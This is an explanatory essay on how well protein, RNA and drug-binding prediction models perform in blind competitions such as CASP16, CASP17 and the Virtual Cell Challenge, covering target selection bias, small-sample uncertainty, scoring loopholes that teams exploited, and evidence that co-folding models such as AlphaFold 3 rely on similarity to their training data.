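Predictions of complexes improved two years later, in CASP15. Zhang and colleagues count a complex as solved if at least one submitted structure scores above 0.5 on each of four measures of accuracy. By that standard, the field solved 31 percent of complexes in CASP14 and 90 percent (37 of 41) in CASP15. Between the two rounds, DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained on complexes, and most groups in CASP15 built it into their methods.

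The best entry from any group overstates the accuracy a biologist can expect, however. If ten groups each had an independent 20 percent chance of getting a target right, at least one would succeed $1-0.8^{10}\approx89$ percent of the time. CASP groups are far from independent, because most run some version of AlphaFold, but a biologist who does not yet know the answer still cannot pick out the best entry. In CASP16, on complexes other than those with antibodies, the leading group's first choices averaged 0.59 on DockQ, which measures from 0 to 1 how accurately a prediction reproduces the contact surface between chains. The best entries averaged 0.72. Even the group most successful at recognising its own best structure did so for only around 60 percent of targets.

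### CASP16: a plateau for single proteins

Scores for single proteins rose slightly in CASP15 and hardly at all in CASP16, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 as a web server at the start of that round. Even on the hardest units, the best prediction had the right overall fold.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the predictions have reached a limit set by the experiments. Measured structures contain errors, so beyond some point a better prediction no longer scores better. Consistent with this, the share of targets predicted to within 1 Å RMSD did not grow, while the number of poor predictions kept falling. Yuan and colleagues also found that predictions agreed better with measured structures based on sharper data, and with those that broke fewer of the known rules of chemistry. For three targets, an assessor compared the predicted and measured structures with the raw data and suggested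 possible improvements to the experimenters' model.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Blurred data tend to come from large and complicated molecules, which are also harder to predict, so the correlation could arise even without a ceiling on scores. Measuring the same target twice is a more direct check. CASP16 could do this for one unusual target, the layer of water and ions around an RNA enzyme, because two independent studies had imaged it. The agreement between the two studies gave an estimate of the best achievable score. The predictions scored considerably lower, though the reasons may include the experimental conditions as well as the quality of the simulations. An equivalent comparison for ordinary proteins would show how much of the plateau is due to experimental error.

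Lower scores seemed to be mainly due to protein size. Of the 21 units whose best GDT_TS was under 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. Yuan and colleagues point out that this is partly a property of the score, because GDT_TS uses the same distance cutoffs for proteins of any length. If a prediction bends a protein 5 degrees too far at one point, an atom 20 Å from the bend moves by about 1.7 Å, and an atom 80 Å away moves by about 7 Å. The same local error therefore lowers a large protein's score far more than a small one's, so the result does not establish that models predict local structure less accurately in large proteins.

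There was no clear evidence of two other suspected weaknesses. Over the last three rounds, the best predictions for membrane proteins were as accurate as those for soluble ones, though there were only 15 membrane units. Scores for viral proteins were only slightly lower on average, but they included some of the lowest overall.

CASP16 provides almost no evidence about how well models predict the structures of proteins without relatives, which should be the hardest case for a model such as AlphaFold 2. The overview reports that alignment depth made little difference to accuracy, but that very few targets had shallow alignments. Yuan and colleagues found that deeper alignments were associated with better predictions, but they used the score that only the top 5 percent of predictions exceed, whereas the overview used the single best score. Looking only at the best of thousands of entries may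 hide a difficulty that most groups had.

Comparisons between methods also suggest that the alignment still matters. The highest-scoring group, Yang-Server, put most of its effort into building better alignments for AlphaFold and scored slightly higher than AlphaFold 3's own server. On seven units, three of them viral, a public server running AlphaFold 2 scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold 3. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 may depend less on a good alignment, though three proteins are weak evidence for that.

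One hard target was a fragment of a viral protein that does not occur naturally in that form, because the experimenters' construct cut off part of a domain. Alignment depth does not measure this kind of novelty. Most groups predicted that the rest of that domain would stay a straight helix, as it probably is in the complete protein, but in the measured structure it folds back and joins a sheet at the other end. Yuan and colleagues think the cut caused the change, and a study of related viral proteins found a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues also note that AlphaFold 2 is known to be insensitive to mutations and truncations. A few groups predicted the shape correctly, including one with four of its five entries.

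### Complexes and antibodies

For complexes, the overview uses a contact score that balances two kinds of error. Suppose the measured structure has 50 contacts between chains, and a prediction has 40, of which 36 are correct. The precision is $36/40=0.9$ and the recall is $36/50=0.72$. The score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.9\times0.72}{0.9+0.72}=0.8.$$

That is roughly the mean and median of the best scores over the 40 complexes in CASP16. The experimental ceiling for these complexes is unknown, but the organisers think it is probably higher. Individual groups did much worse than the best entries. On about half the targets, most groups failed to reach a DockQ of 0.5.

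It is hard to tell whether the field improved between CASP15 and CASP16, because the targets changed. Zhang and colleagues used ColabFold, a public program built on AlphaFold, to gauge how difficult the targets were. Excluding antibodies, the top group's average DockQ rose from 0.55 to 0.59, but ColabFold's rose by the same amount, from 0.43 to 0.47, which suggests that the targets were easier. However, the CASP16 version of ColabFold used newer databases and newer AlphaFold weights. If those made ColabFold better, the comparison understates the field's progress.

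Zhang and colleagues then paired each CASP16 target with a CASP15 target of similar difficulty. The best entries averaged 0.72 in CASP16 and 0.67 in CASP15, but with only 40 targets, that difference could easily be chance ($p=0.29$). They also drew many random samples of CASP15 targets, weighted to match the difficulty of CASP16, and few of the samples did as well as CASP16. They conclude that there was moderate progress, probably due to AlphaFold 3 and to groups generating many more candidate structures.

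Accuracy was lower for larger complexes. It was also lower where the alignments contained less varied sequences, especially at contacts between two different proteins. No group correctly predicted the arrangement of the largest complex, which has 27 chains. In this complex, the same two proteins bind each other in four different ways. Another target, an enzyme from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, has a large hole in the middle. AlphaFold tends to produce compact structures, and most entries left little or no hole.

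CASP16 also asked groups to predict complexes without knowing the stoichiometry (the number of copies of each subunit), which researchers usually don't know either. Many groups got it right for about 70 percent of the targets, but they usually took it from related complexes that were already known.

Complexes of antibodies and the molecules they bind, called antigens, are especially hard to predict. The alignment can show which parts of two proteins touch only if the proteins evolved together, and an antibody and its antigen did not. If AlphaFold relies on this evidence, it should be less accurate on these targets. CASP16 had eight such targets, including three with nanobodies, small antibody fragments of a kind that llamas produce. On five of the eight, at least 95 percent of the predictions scored below 0.4 on DockQ. ColabFold's average score was 0.05.

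One group, kozakovvajda, did much better, succeeding on more than 60 percent of these targets, though it still scored poorly on three of the eight. It began with docking, an older technique that treats the two proteins as solid shapes and searches for positions where they fit together with favourable physical forces. Zhang and colleagues found that the group clearly outperformed AlphaFold 3, even when AlphaFold 3 was run 1,000 times per target. The group succeeded on a llama nanobody bound to human haemoglobin, a target on which at least 95 percent of predictions scored 0.2 or lower.

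This supports the view that the missing evolutionary evidence is a weakness of the usual approach rather than a limit on what anyone can predict. But the group also used versions of AlphaFold to refine its candidates, and the organisers say it is unclear how much of the success came from the docking. Zhang and colleagues decline to call the result a breakthrough because it is based on so few targets.

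Models can sometimes predict a complex well even when its proteins share no evolutionary history. Two other targets each paired a viral protein with a human one, which should also leave little evolutionary evidence, yet the better entries reached a DockQ of about 0.5 on one and 0.6 on the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the viral proteins bind where other proteins already bind on the human protein. If so, these targets combined a new pairing with a familiar binding site.

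CASP16 also tested the binding of small molecules, where AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group on well-known drug targets.

### RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and like proteins, many RNA molecules fold into definite shapes. RNA is a useful comparison with proteins because the deep learning methods are similar but the training data are far scarcer. In 2024, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, released only 116 structures made of RNA alone.

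CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and the best deep learning methods did no better on them than older methods based on physics and known fragments. Predictions could be reasonable when a related structure was available as a template, but almost all entries from both types of method were poor without one. The top group, Vfold, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3.

Most groups correctly predicted the standard base pairs, which hold a double helix together, so the helical stretches were often accurate. Predictions of the unusual pairs, which help to fix how the helices pack against each other, were mostly wrong. For one target, the closest prediction had nearly all the standard pairs but none of the six unusual ones, and it included one that does not exist.

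Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of training structures is the most likely reason, but they say RNA may be inherently harder to predict because its parts interact differently. The CASP16 results don't show which explanation is right. The older methods failed in the same cases, which suggests that the shortage is not the only cause, since a method based purely on physics should not need a template. But in practice these methods also use known structures, which weakens this evidence.

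A later RNA competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, gave a similar result, with the advance coming in template-based prediction. CASP's organisers cite the contest and CASP16 as evidence against claims that deep learning has solved RNA structure prediction, because the new methods were usually no better than classical ones and both failed badly when no related structure existed. Better use of templates helps biologists only when their RNA has a relative with a known structure.

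### Molecules with more than one shape

Because a protein's shape can depend on what is bound to it, one sequence can have several correct structures. CASP16 included ten such targets. For five of them, according to *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*, some groups modelled both shapes reasonably accurately, scoring above 0.75 on TM-score, which measures overall similarity from 0 to 1. No group reached that level on three RNA targets and one protein-DNA complex.

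A prediction can score 0.75 without capturing what distinguishes the two shapes. Groups accurately predicted a previously unknown state for only one target, a barrel-shaped membrane protein whose strands bend inward to grip a small molecule. Its empty form was already available as a template. The most successful groups ran AlphaFold 2 many times with varied alignments and chose among the results. For a viral spike protein with an open and a closed form, most entries for both forms resembled the open one, even though the groups knew they had to predict two.

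Scoring is also less certain here. For one RNA switch, the closest prediction lay between the two measured shapes. That prediction may be wrong, or the molecule may pass through an intermediate shape that no experiment has detected. Another challenge concerned a flexible link of six amino acids between two parts of a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes and state how often each occurs, and the assessors compared the whole collection with two kinds of laboratory data. None of the 35 submissions closely matched both. Those that best fitted one kind did not rank highly on the other, which might reflect errors in the measurements as well as in the predictions.

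### CASP17

The organisers chose the categories of the 2026 round largely from this list of failures. They said they wanted to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning "has yet to deliver", particularly where success would have practical uses. Antibody complexes got their own category, which also included the receptors that immune cells use to recognise their targets. The nucleic acid category covered RNA and DNA structures without known relatives. The categories for drug-like molecules, molecules with multiple shapes, and estimating a prediction's accuracy returned.

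The organisers replaced ordinary proteins with a category for difficult ones, such as those with shallow alignments, those from viruses or parasites, and complexes of more than 1,000 amino acids. The category also included membrane proteins. Earlier rounds had found no deficit for these, but that finding was based on only 15 units over three rounds, so a further test was reasonable. The organisers first released all protein targets without stoichiometry, then supplied it for complexes in a second stage.

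During the season, CASP (2026) listed 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets released without stoichiometry, so RNA had become about as large a part of the contest as proteins. By then, 186 groups had submitted nearly 26,000 predictions.

CASP scheduled the results for the end of November 2026, to coincide with its conference in Rome. On 30 November, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report on a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The information came from the supercomputer centre, so this is a winning team's account of its own results. The report lists first places for single proteins, stoichiometry, complexes overall and immune complexes, among others. For complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, the team came first among the automatic servers.

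The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures. The leading groups in CASP16 used a similar approach, relying on better alignments and many candidate structures.

CASP's rankings typically use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's score lies above or below the average for a target, so a first place does not show how accurate the predictions were. CASP's *TS Analysis* for the 2024 round, for example, adds up the z-scores over all the targets. If most groups score 20 on a target and one scores 40, that group gets a high z-score for a structure that is mostly wrong. Mao and Yang give ranks but no accuracy scores, so the first place for immune complexes could have come with a large advance on antibodies or with none.

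## What do prediction competitions leave untested?

Blindness and novelty are separate properties of a test, because an unpublished structure may still closely resemble published ones.

CASP16 included three antibodies against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), all of which bind the same stretch of about 40 amino acids in a protein on the virus's surface. The structures of these three complexes were unpublished, but five structures of other antibodies bound to that stretch were already public. According to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reports from the laboratories that supplied targets, several groups predicted two of the three complexes accurately, with contact scores of up to 0.87. No group predicted the third accurately, and the best score was 0.625.

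The five earlier structures probably contributed to the two successes, since one loop in the stretch looks much the same in all five, but they do not seem to explain them fully. The rest of the stretch changes shape from one antibody to another, and it took new shapes in the CASP16 targets. The earlier structures were also just as available for the third target, which was harder for reasons the experimenters could not explain. In that target, the antibody loop that most often causes trouble was shorter than in the other two, and the contact area was similar.

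Unlike the organisers of a blind test, the builders of a benchmark with a similarity split can choose how unfamiliar its test cases are. But the answers are public, so developers can tune their models to them. To test models on unfamiliar cases without such tuning, organisers need to keep the answers secret and record how closely each case resembles the data that was public at the time.

### How a structure becomes a target

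CASP can only use structures that a laboratory chose to study and managed to solve. Of the 103 structures that laboratories proposed for CASP16, 99 came from X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy. Both methods work best on molecules that hold a definite shape, so proteins with long floppy stretches are less likely to become targets.

The effect of this selection on the average score has a simple form. Let $a(x)$ be a model's accuracy on research problems of kind $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the chance that such a problem becomes a target. Averaging over all research problems, the expected score is

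$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}=\mathbb{E}[a]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,a)}{\mathbb{E}[s]}.$$

The score equals the accuracy on a typical problem, $\mathbb{E}[a]$, only if selection is uncorrelated with accuracy. Suppose half of all research problems are easy and half are hard, and a model is 90 percent accurate on the easy ones and 40 percent accurate on the hard ones. Its accuracy on a typical problem is then 65 percent. If easy problems are three times as likely to become targets, the model will score 77.5 percent. If the organisers look for hard cases until these make up 80 percent of the targets, it will score 50 percent.

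Nobody knows the sign of the covariance for CASP16. Rigid proteins may be easier both to measure and to predict, which would make the scores too high. But laboratories may not bother to measure a protein that AlphaFold already predicts well, which would make the scores too low.

A round provides almost no evidence about inputs for which $s(x)$ is close to zero, as it was for proteins with shallow alignments in CASP16. The 15 membrane units from three rounds provide little more. If the true rate of bad failures on membrane proteins were one in ten, the chance of seeing none in 15 independent cases would be $0.9^{15}\approx0.21$, so a weakness of that size could easily go unnoticed.

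For the 2026 round, CASP instead sought targets that are hard for current models. In its call for targets, it told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a protein AlphaFold 3 predicts well is probably not a suitable challenge, while one it predicts poorly is welcome. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting scores will understate accuracy on typical problems, so scores lower than those in CASP16 will not show that the models have got worse.

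Selecting targets by one model's failures also biases comparisons with that model. Suppose two models are each right on 70 percent of proteins, and their errors are independent. On the proteins that the first model gets wrong, it scores zero, while the second still scores 70 percent. In practice, different models' errors overlap, and CASP17 uses a rule of thumb rather than a strict filter, so the bias should be much smaller, though it would still favour AlphaFold 3's competitors.

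### Five successes in eight

The best result on antibody complexes in CASP16 was five successes in eight targets, by the group kozakovvajda. If the targets were independent draws from all such complexes, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95 percent range for the true success rate. With $\hat p=5/8$, $n=8$ and $z=1.96$,

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\approx0.58\pm0.28,$$

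or 31 to 86 percent. A more cautious method, which uses the exact binomial probabilities, gives 24 to 91 percent. The group's method might therefore fail on most antibody complexes or succeed on nearly all of them. It would take about 90 targets to narrow the range to ten percentage points on either side.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The eight targets are not independent, because three of them are the RSV antibodies, which bind the same piece of the same protein. The group also attracted attention because it did best, and the top group in a large field has usually had some luck. For CASP17 the organisers asked for a varied set of unrelated immune complexes, which would make the targets more independent and, if enough laboratories responded, more numerous.

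### Supplied information and the best entry

In CASP15, where the field solved 90 percent of complexes, the organisers told groups how many copies of each chain to expect. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the main CASP16 scores for complexes also come from predictions made with the copy numbers provided. A wrong copy number usually spoils the whole structure.

A laboratory has already solved the structure of every complex in the contest, so groups know that the chains bind each other even without the numbers. A program that predicted a convincing contact between any two proteins would not be penalised, but it would be useless to a biologist who wants to know whether two proteins bind at all.

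The experimenters' reports in Alexander and colleagues' paper show how far the best entry can be from a typical one. One target was the enzyme complex that copies the genome of a bornavirus. The experimenters judged that 34 of 71 predictions would have led them to biological conclusions similar to those from their own structure. Another was a tail fibre from a virus that infects bacteria. Thirty groups correctly predicted a long straight rod, and 33 predicted a fibre folded into a ball. A biologist who picked one of the predictions for either target at random would have had slightly less than an even chance of a useful one, although both targets look like successes if only the best entry counts.

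### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Some scoring rules also let a team raise its score without predicting any better. This happened in 2025 in the first Virtual Cell Challenge, run by the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Teams had to predict how turning down one gene in human embryonic stem cells changes the activity of other genes. Sequencing can measure thousands of these changes at once. Arc turned down 300 genes, one at a time, in about 300,000 cells, and gave the teams some of the results for training while keeping others secret.

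Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three metrics. Mean absolute error was the average difference between predicted and measured activity across all genes. The differential expression score measured how well a model identified the genes whose activity had changed. The perturbation discrimination score measured whether a prediction was closer to the true effect of the right gene than to the true effects of other genes. If the right gene comes in place $r$ among $N$ candidates, ordered by distance from the prediction, the score is

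$$1-\frac{r-1}{N-1},$$

so a perfect match scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

The distance was the sum of the absolute differences over all genes. Suppose that turning down gene A changes two other genes by (4, 0), turning down gene B changes them by (0, 1), and a model predicts (1, 0) for A. The prediction is 3 away from A's true effect and 2 away from B's, so the match fails. Multiplied by 100, the prediction is 96 away from A's effect and 101 away from B's, so the match succeeds, although the predicted change is now 25 times too large.

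Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, show why this works in general. Write $\hat\Delta_j$ for the predicted change in gene $j$, $\Delta_j$ for the true change under some candidate, and $c$ for the multiplier. Once $c$ is large enough,

$$|c\hat\Delta_j-\Delta_j|=c|\hat\Delta_j|-\mathrm{sign}(\hat\Delta_j)\,\Delta_j$$

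for every gene with a non-zero prediction. The term $c|\hat\Delta_j|$ is the same for all candidates, so it cannot affect their order. Only the signs of the predictions still matter, and they matter most for genes with large true changes.

Inflated predictions raise mean absolute error, but the scoring limited the penalty. Each metric gave between 0 and 1 point for improvement over a simple baseline, which predicted the average training effect every time, and a team that did worse than the baseline got 0 however much worse it was. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, Lapierre reports that the winner's error was more than 37 times the baseline's and was the lowest in the top ten. If the scale had continued below zero in proportion, that error would have scored about −36, and the other two metrics could have added at most 2 points. Lapierre, who took part himself, calculates that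 all of the top 50 teams would have had negative totals without the floor at 0.

Participants knew about this while the contest was running. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) described data transformations that could sometimes make random numbers score higher than the leading models. A team of classmates dropped their plans for a model and looked for ways to exploit the differential expression score (Chu, in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*). Much of the data used as the right answer for that score was also noise. Lapierre split the cells for each gene into two halves and scored one half as a prediction of the other, and this real data from the same experiment earned only about 39 percent.

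Liu and colleagues deny that scaling is "hacking". They used effects measured in a line of leukaemia cells as predictions for the stem cells. The discrimination score was barely above guessing with the contest's distance, but close to 0.8 when they compared only the direction of the effects. The predictions therefore contained real information, and scaling allowed the contest's score to reflect it. This is a fair point, though the team had used scaling in its own entry, which came third, and inflated predictions are still no use to a biologist who wants to know how much a gene's activity will change. They suggest scoring direction alone, or fixing the overall size of each prediction before measuring distances.

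Arc thought it unfair to change the rules halfway through, so it added a separate Generalist Prize for the entry, among 50 leading ones, with the best average rank on seven metrics. It also conceded that models did not yet beat naive baselines consistently across all metrics.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that a narrow scoring rule encourages teams to optimise for the metric instead of the biology. The new ranking combined six metrics. The organisers provided no training set, and teams had to predict responses in six cell lines for which they had seen only the undisturbed state. Three lines were used for a public leaderboard and three for the final test.

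A team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, against the runner-up's 0.3348, and Illumina (2026) called its predictions "highly accurate". But Arc's own analysis, as reported in DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), found that on the leaderboard cells Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 significantly changed genes when the experimenter turned down a single gene, whereas the experiments typically found 22 to 44. It also found that the ten leading models predicted responses that were too alike across cell types, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 compared with 0.55 in the measurements. Noise in the measurements may account for some of that gap, because it makes real responses look less alike than they are.

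The scores still depended partly on details with little biological meaning. Teams had to turn each predicted average response into a set of individual cells, and Arc found that changing only this step could move a score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

The test used new cell lines, but public experiments on the leukaemia line had already covered 277 of the 300 test genes. The leading teams started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them for the new cell lines. Their scores are therefore little evidence of how well their methods would work for genes that nobody has yet turned down in any cell.

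### Predictions that a laboratory makes and tests

In CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments), participants nominate small molecules that they expect to bind a given protein, and a laboratory obtains and tests them. The assessment does not require a structure solved beforehand, and molecules that fail to bind count against the method. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention that only one of CASP16's drug-binding targets came from a search for new classes of compound, and it came from a CACHE experiment.

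In this design, the predictors, rather than the experimenters, choose which molecules the laboratory tests. The laboratory tests no others, so nobody finds out if every method overlooks a good binder. A success rate of 10 percent among the nominated molecules also means little without the success rate for molecules a chemist chose by hand.

AIntibody applies the same idea to antibodies. Its organisers made and tested 511 antibodies that 29 organisations had designed or selected. The target was the part of the coronavirus spike that attaches to human cells, which is among the most thoroughly studied proteins. Plentiful data on the target give a model more to copy. Aureka (2026), a company that won one of the tasks, argues that this abundance makes the test more demanding, because a model can stand out only by learning the rules of binding instead of memorising examples. Although the test was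 blind and the designs may well have been new, they had to bind a familiar protein.

The OpenADMET challenges test predictions of drugs' absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). The organisers withhold laboratory measurements on a set of compounds until the contest closes. One contest used nine properties measured in a real drug programme for diseases including dementia, according to Inductive Bio (2026), a company that took part. Inductive Bio's *Inductive Places First in OpenADMET CYP Inhibition Challenge* (2026) describes a later contest, which involved predicting how strongly 750 compounds block four enzymes that break down drugs.

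With 750 independent cases, the 95 percent confidence interval around a success rate of 62.5 percent would be only about plus or minus 3.5 points. But chemists tend to make compounds in families of close relatives, so the effective number of cases is probably lower. Using compounds from a real programme makes the test close to what drug chemists need, at least for that programme, though another company's compounds may be quite different.

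### Why competitions are still worth running

Developers who test their own models choose the cases, the baseline and which results to publish. They can fool themselves at every step, as the leakage and weak baselines in the published literature show. In a competition, somebody else chooses the cases and withholds the answers, and competitors have every reason to look for flaws in the scoring. The problems with the Virtual Cell Challenge came out within months because hundreds of teams were studying the same metrics and arguing about them in public. A flawed private benchmark could go unnoticed for years. Arc defends its contest by arguing that only public measurement can show how far the field is from its goal, and it is hard to think of a stronger public check on claims about new cases.

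Organisers can also fix a contest once they know what is wrong with it. CASP began to withhold the number of chains, and Arc widened its set of metrics and removed the training data. But after such changes, scores from different years no longer measure the same thing. Using ColabFold to gauge the difficulty of each round only partly solves this problem. It works less well if organisers pick targets because AlphaFold 3 fails on them, since ColabFold will probably fail on many of the same ones. CASP could instead set aside a random sample of the structures that laboratories offer and report scores on it separately each round. The sample would still contain only structures that laboratories had solved and chosen to offer.

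## Do models of drug binding work on unfamiliar proteins and molecules?

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to particular proteins. A chemist who knows a molecule's pose, meaning its position and shape when bound, can see which of its parts touch the protein and which are worth changing. Docking programs search for the position where the molecule fits best, but they need a known protein structure. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 need only the protein's sequence and a description of the molecule's atoms and bonds.

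AlphaFold 3's best-known result on this task comes from PoseBusters, a benchmark that checks whether poses are accurate and physically plausible. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of the ligands within 2 Å RMSD of their measured positions. The previous best was 38 percent, by the deep learning program DiffDock. Given the location of the binding site as well, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 percent, compared with about 60 percent for AutoDock Vina, a popular docking program.

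Drug chemists mostly need binding poses for molecules that nobody has measured in any protein, and sometimes for proteins that nobody has studied with a drug. PoseBusters contains few such cases.

### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) describe Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes containing 3,047 ligands. They tested four models: AlphaFold 3 and three with similar designs (Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). All of the structures in the benchmark became public after 30 September 2021, the models' training cut-off.

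For each test complex, they searched the training data for the closest match, using the measure

$$\text{similarity}=100\times c\times s.$$

Here $c$ is the share of the amino acids around the test ligand that are also found in the training pocket. The factor $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the two bound ligands overlap in volume and in the placement of chemical features, such as groups that can form hydrogen bonds. If $c$ is 90 percent and $s$ is 0.5, the similarity is 45. A low similarity can therefore mean that the pocket is new, or that the ligand binds to a familiar pocket in a new pose.

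A prediction counted as a success if it placed the ligand within 2 Å RMSD of its measured position and scored above 0.8 on LDDT-PLI. LDDT-PLI runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted distances between ligand and protein atoms match the measured ones. Docking studies usually apply only the RMSD condition because they take the protein structure as given, whereas a co-folding model can also get the protein wrong.

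All four models succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell, and the trend was the same when success was judged by the RMSD condition alone. Three quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses and 87 percent of the complexes in PoseBusters had a similarity above 50, even though every structure in Runs N' Poses was newer than the training data. An average over recent structures therefore mostly reflects performance on familiar ones, and AlphaFold 3's 81 percent is weak evidence of how well it predicts unfamiliar ones.

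The usual filters for removing familiar test cases miss some of them. One common rule treats a protein as new if it shares less than 40 percent of its sequence with every training protein, but Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs below that limit with the same fold, pocket and way of binding. Comparing ligands by their chemical fragments also missed pairs of molecules that have different fragments but bind in nearly the same pose.

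Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar complexes are inherently harder to predict. They gave the docking program Glide the measured protein structure, with its pocket already shaped around the ligand, and had it put the ligand back. Glide did about equally well at all levels of similarity, which is good evidence that the unfamiliar complexes are physically ordinary. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires the structure one is trying to predict.

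Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is probably a new pose in an otherwise familiar pocket. For each of the four models, at least 90 percent of predictions scored above 0.8 on a measure of the pocket's structure, so choosing the wrong pocket is not usually why they fail. Even among complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the closest training protein shared more than 60 percent of the sequence on average.

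However, a pocket can be in the right place but have the wrong detailed shape. When the researchers docked ligands into protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, the success rate again fell as similarity decreased, and supplying the pocket's true location only partly helped. Small errors in the surrounding protein may therefore explain some of the misplaced ligands.

The researchers also tested a method that copies from the training data. It takes the most similar training complex, lays the new molecule over the old ligand and adjusts it slightly to avoid collisions. On familiar complexes, it did almost as well as AlphaFold 3 when judged by RMSD alone. The copying method had an advantage, because the researchers used the true answer to find the most similar training complex. But the result shows that a high score on familiar complexes requires little more than a good template.

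Models still predicted some unfamiliar complexes accurately, most of which contained ligands with at least 100 close analogues in the training data. These ligands include relatives of amino acids and the helper molecules that many enzymes use, and they appear in many different pockets. When these ligands were excluded, accuracy fell more steadily as similarity to the training data decreased. This suggests that a model can learn to place a molecule in a new pocket after seeing enough examples in other pockets, but few drug-like molecules have that many measured structures.

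Outside reviewers of the preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025), raised two concerns about the data. AlphaFold 3's developers had used some structures from after the training cut-off to choose between versions of the model, so the benchmark may not be entirely independent. The reviewers also thought that the limit on experimental quality was too loose. Any overlap would tend to raise AlphaFold 3's scores, so it is unlikely to explain the model's failures. Less accurate experimental data for the unfamiliar structures could explain them, but Glide should then have done worse on those structures too.

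### Destroying the binding site

A model could do well on familiar complexes because it has learned which contacts hold a ligand in place, or because it associates a type of protein with a pose. Masters and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the amino acids that touch the ligand, which removed the usual contacts but left the rest of the protein unchanged.

They changed the amino acids in three ways. The first replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything the ligand could bind to. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-avoiding ring should fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

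The first test used CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, and ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's binding pocket help hold ATP by attracting its chain of three negatively charged phosphate groups. On the natural protein, AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its true position, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the least accurate of the four models tested, was off by 2.2 Å. After the researchers changed 11 amino acids to glycine, all four models still predicted essentially the same pose. When the researchers changed them to phenylalanine instead, some models shifted the ATP, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms.

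All four models had trained on the CDK2 complex, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, another enzyme, with an inhibitor in its ATP pocket. This complex was not in the training data, and its similarity to the closest training complex was 46 on the Runs N' Poses scale. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted the natural pose correctly and still placed the inhibitor close to that pose after each of the three kinds of change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicted the wrong pose even before any changes.

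They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard docking set. After every change they made, more than half of the poses that had been correct for the natural protein stayed within 2 Å of the natural pose. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78 percent had the ligand in its natural pose before the change, and between 42 and 52 percent did afterwards. The set dates from 2016, so AlphaFold 3 had probably trained on most of the natural complexes. The 285 cases therefore show how common the behaviour is on familiar complexes, but the only evidence from an unseen complex is MEK1.

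Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answers come from chemical reasoning and computer simulation. Masters and colleagues simulated the CDK2 variants atom by atom and estimated how often ATP would be bound:

| CDK2 pocket | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Natural | 0.61 |
| Changed to glycine | 0.42 |
| Filled with phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |

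The glycine test is therefore much weaker evidence against the models than it looks. In the simulation, ATP still binds fairly often because it keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone, so a model that leaves it in place may be right. The other two changes give stronger evidence against the models. A co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere even if it does not bind, so some wrong position was inevitable in those tests. But a model that had learned the physics should at least have avoided overlapping atoms.

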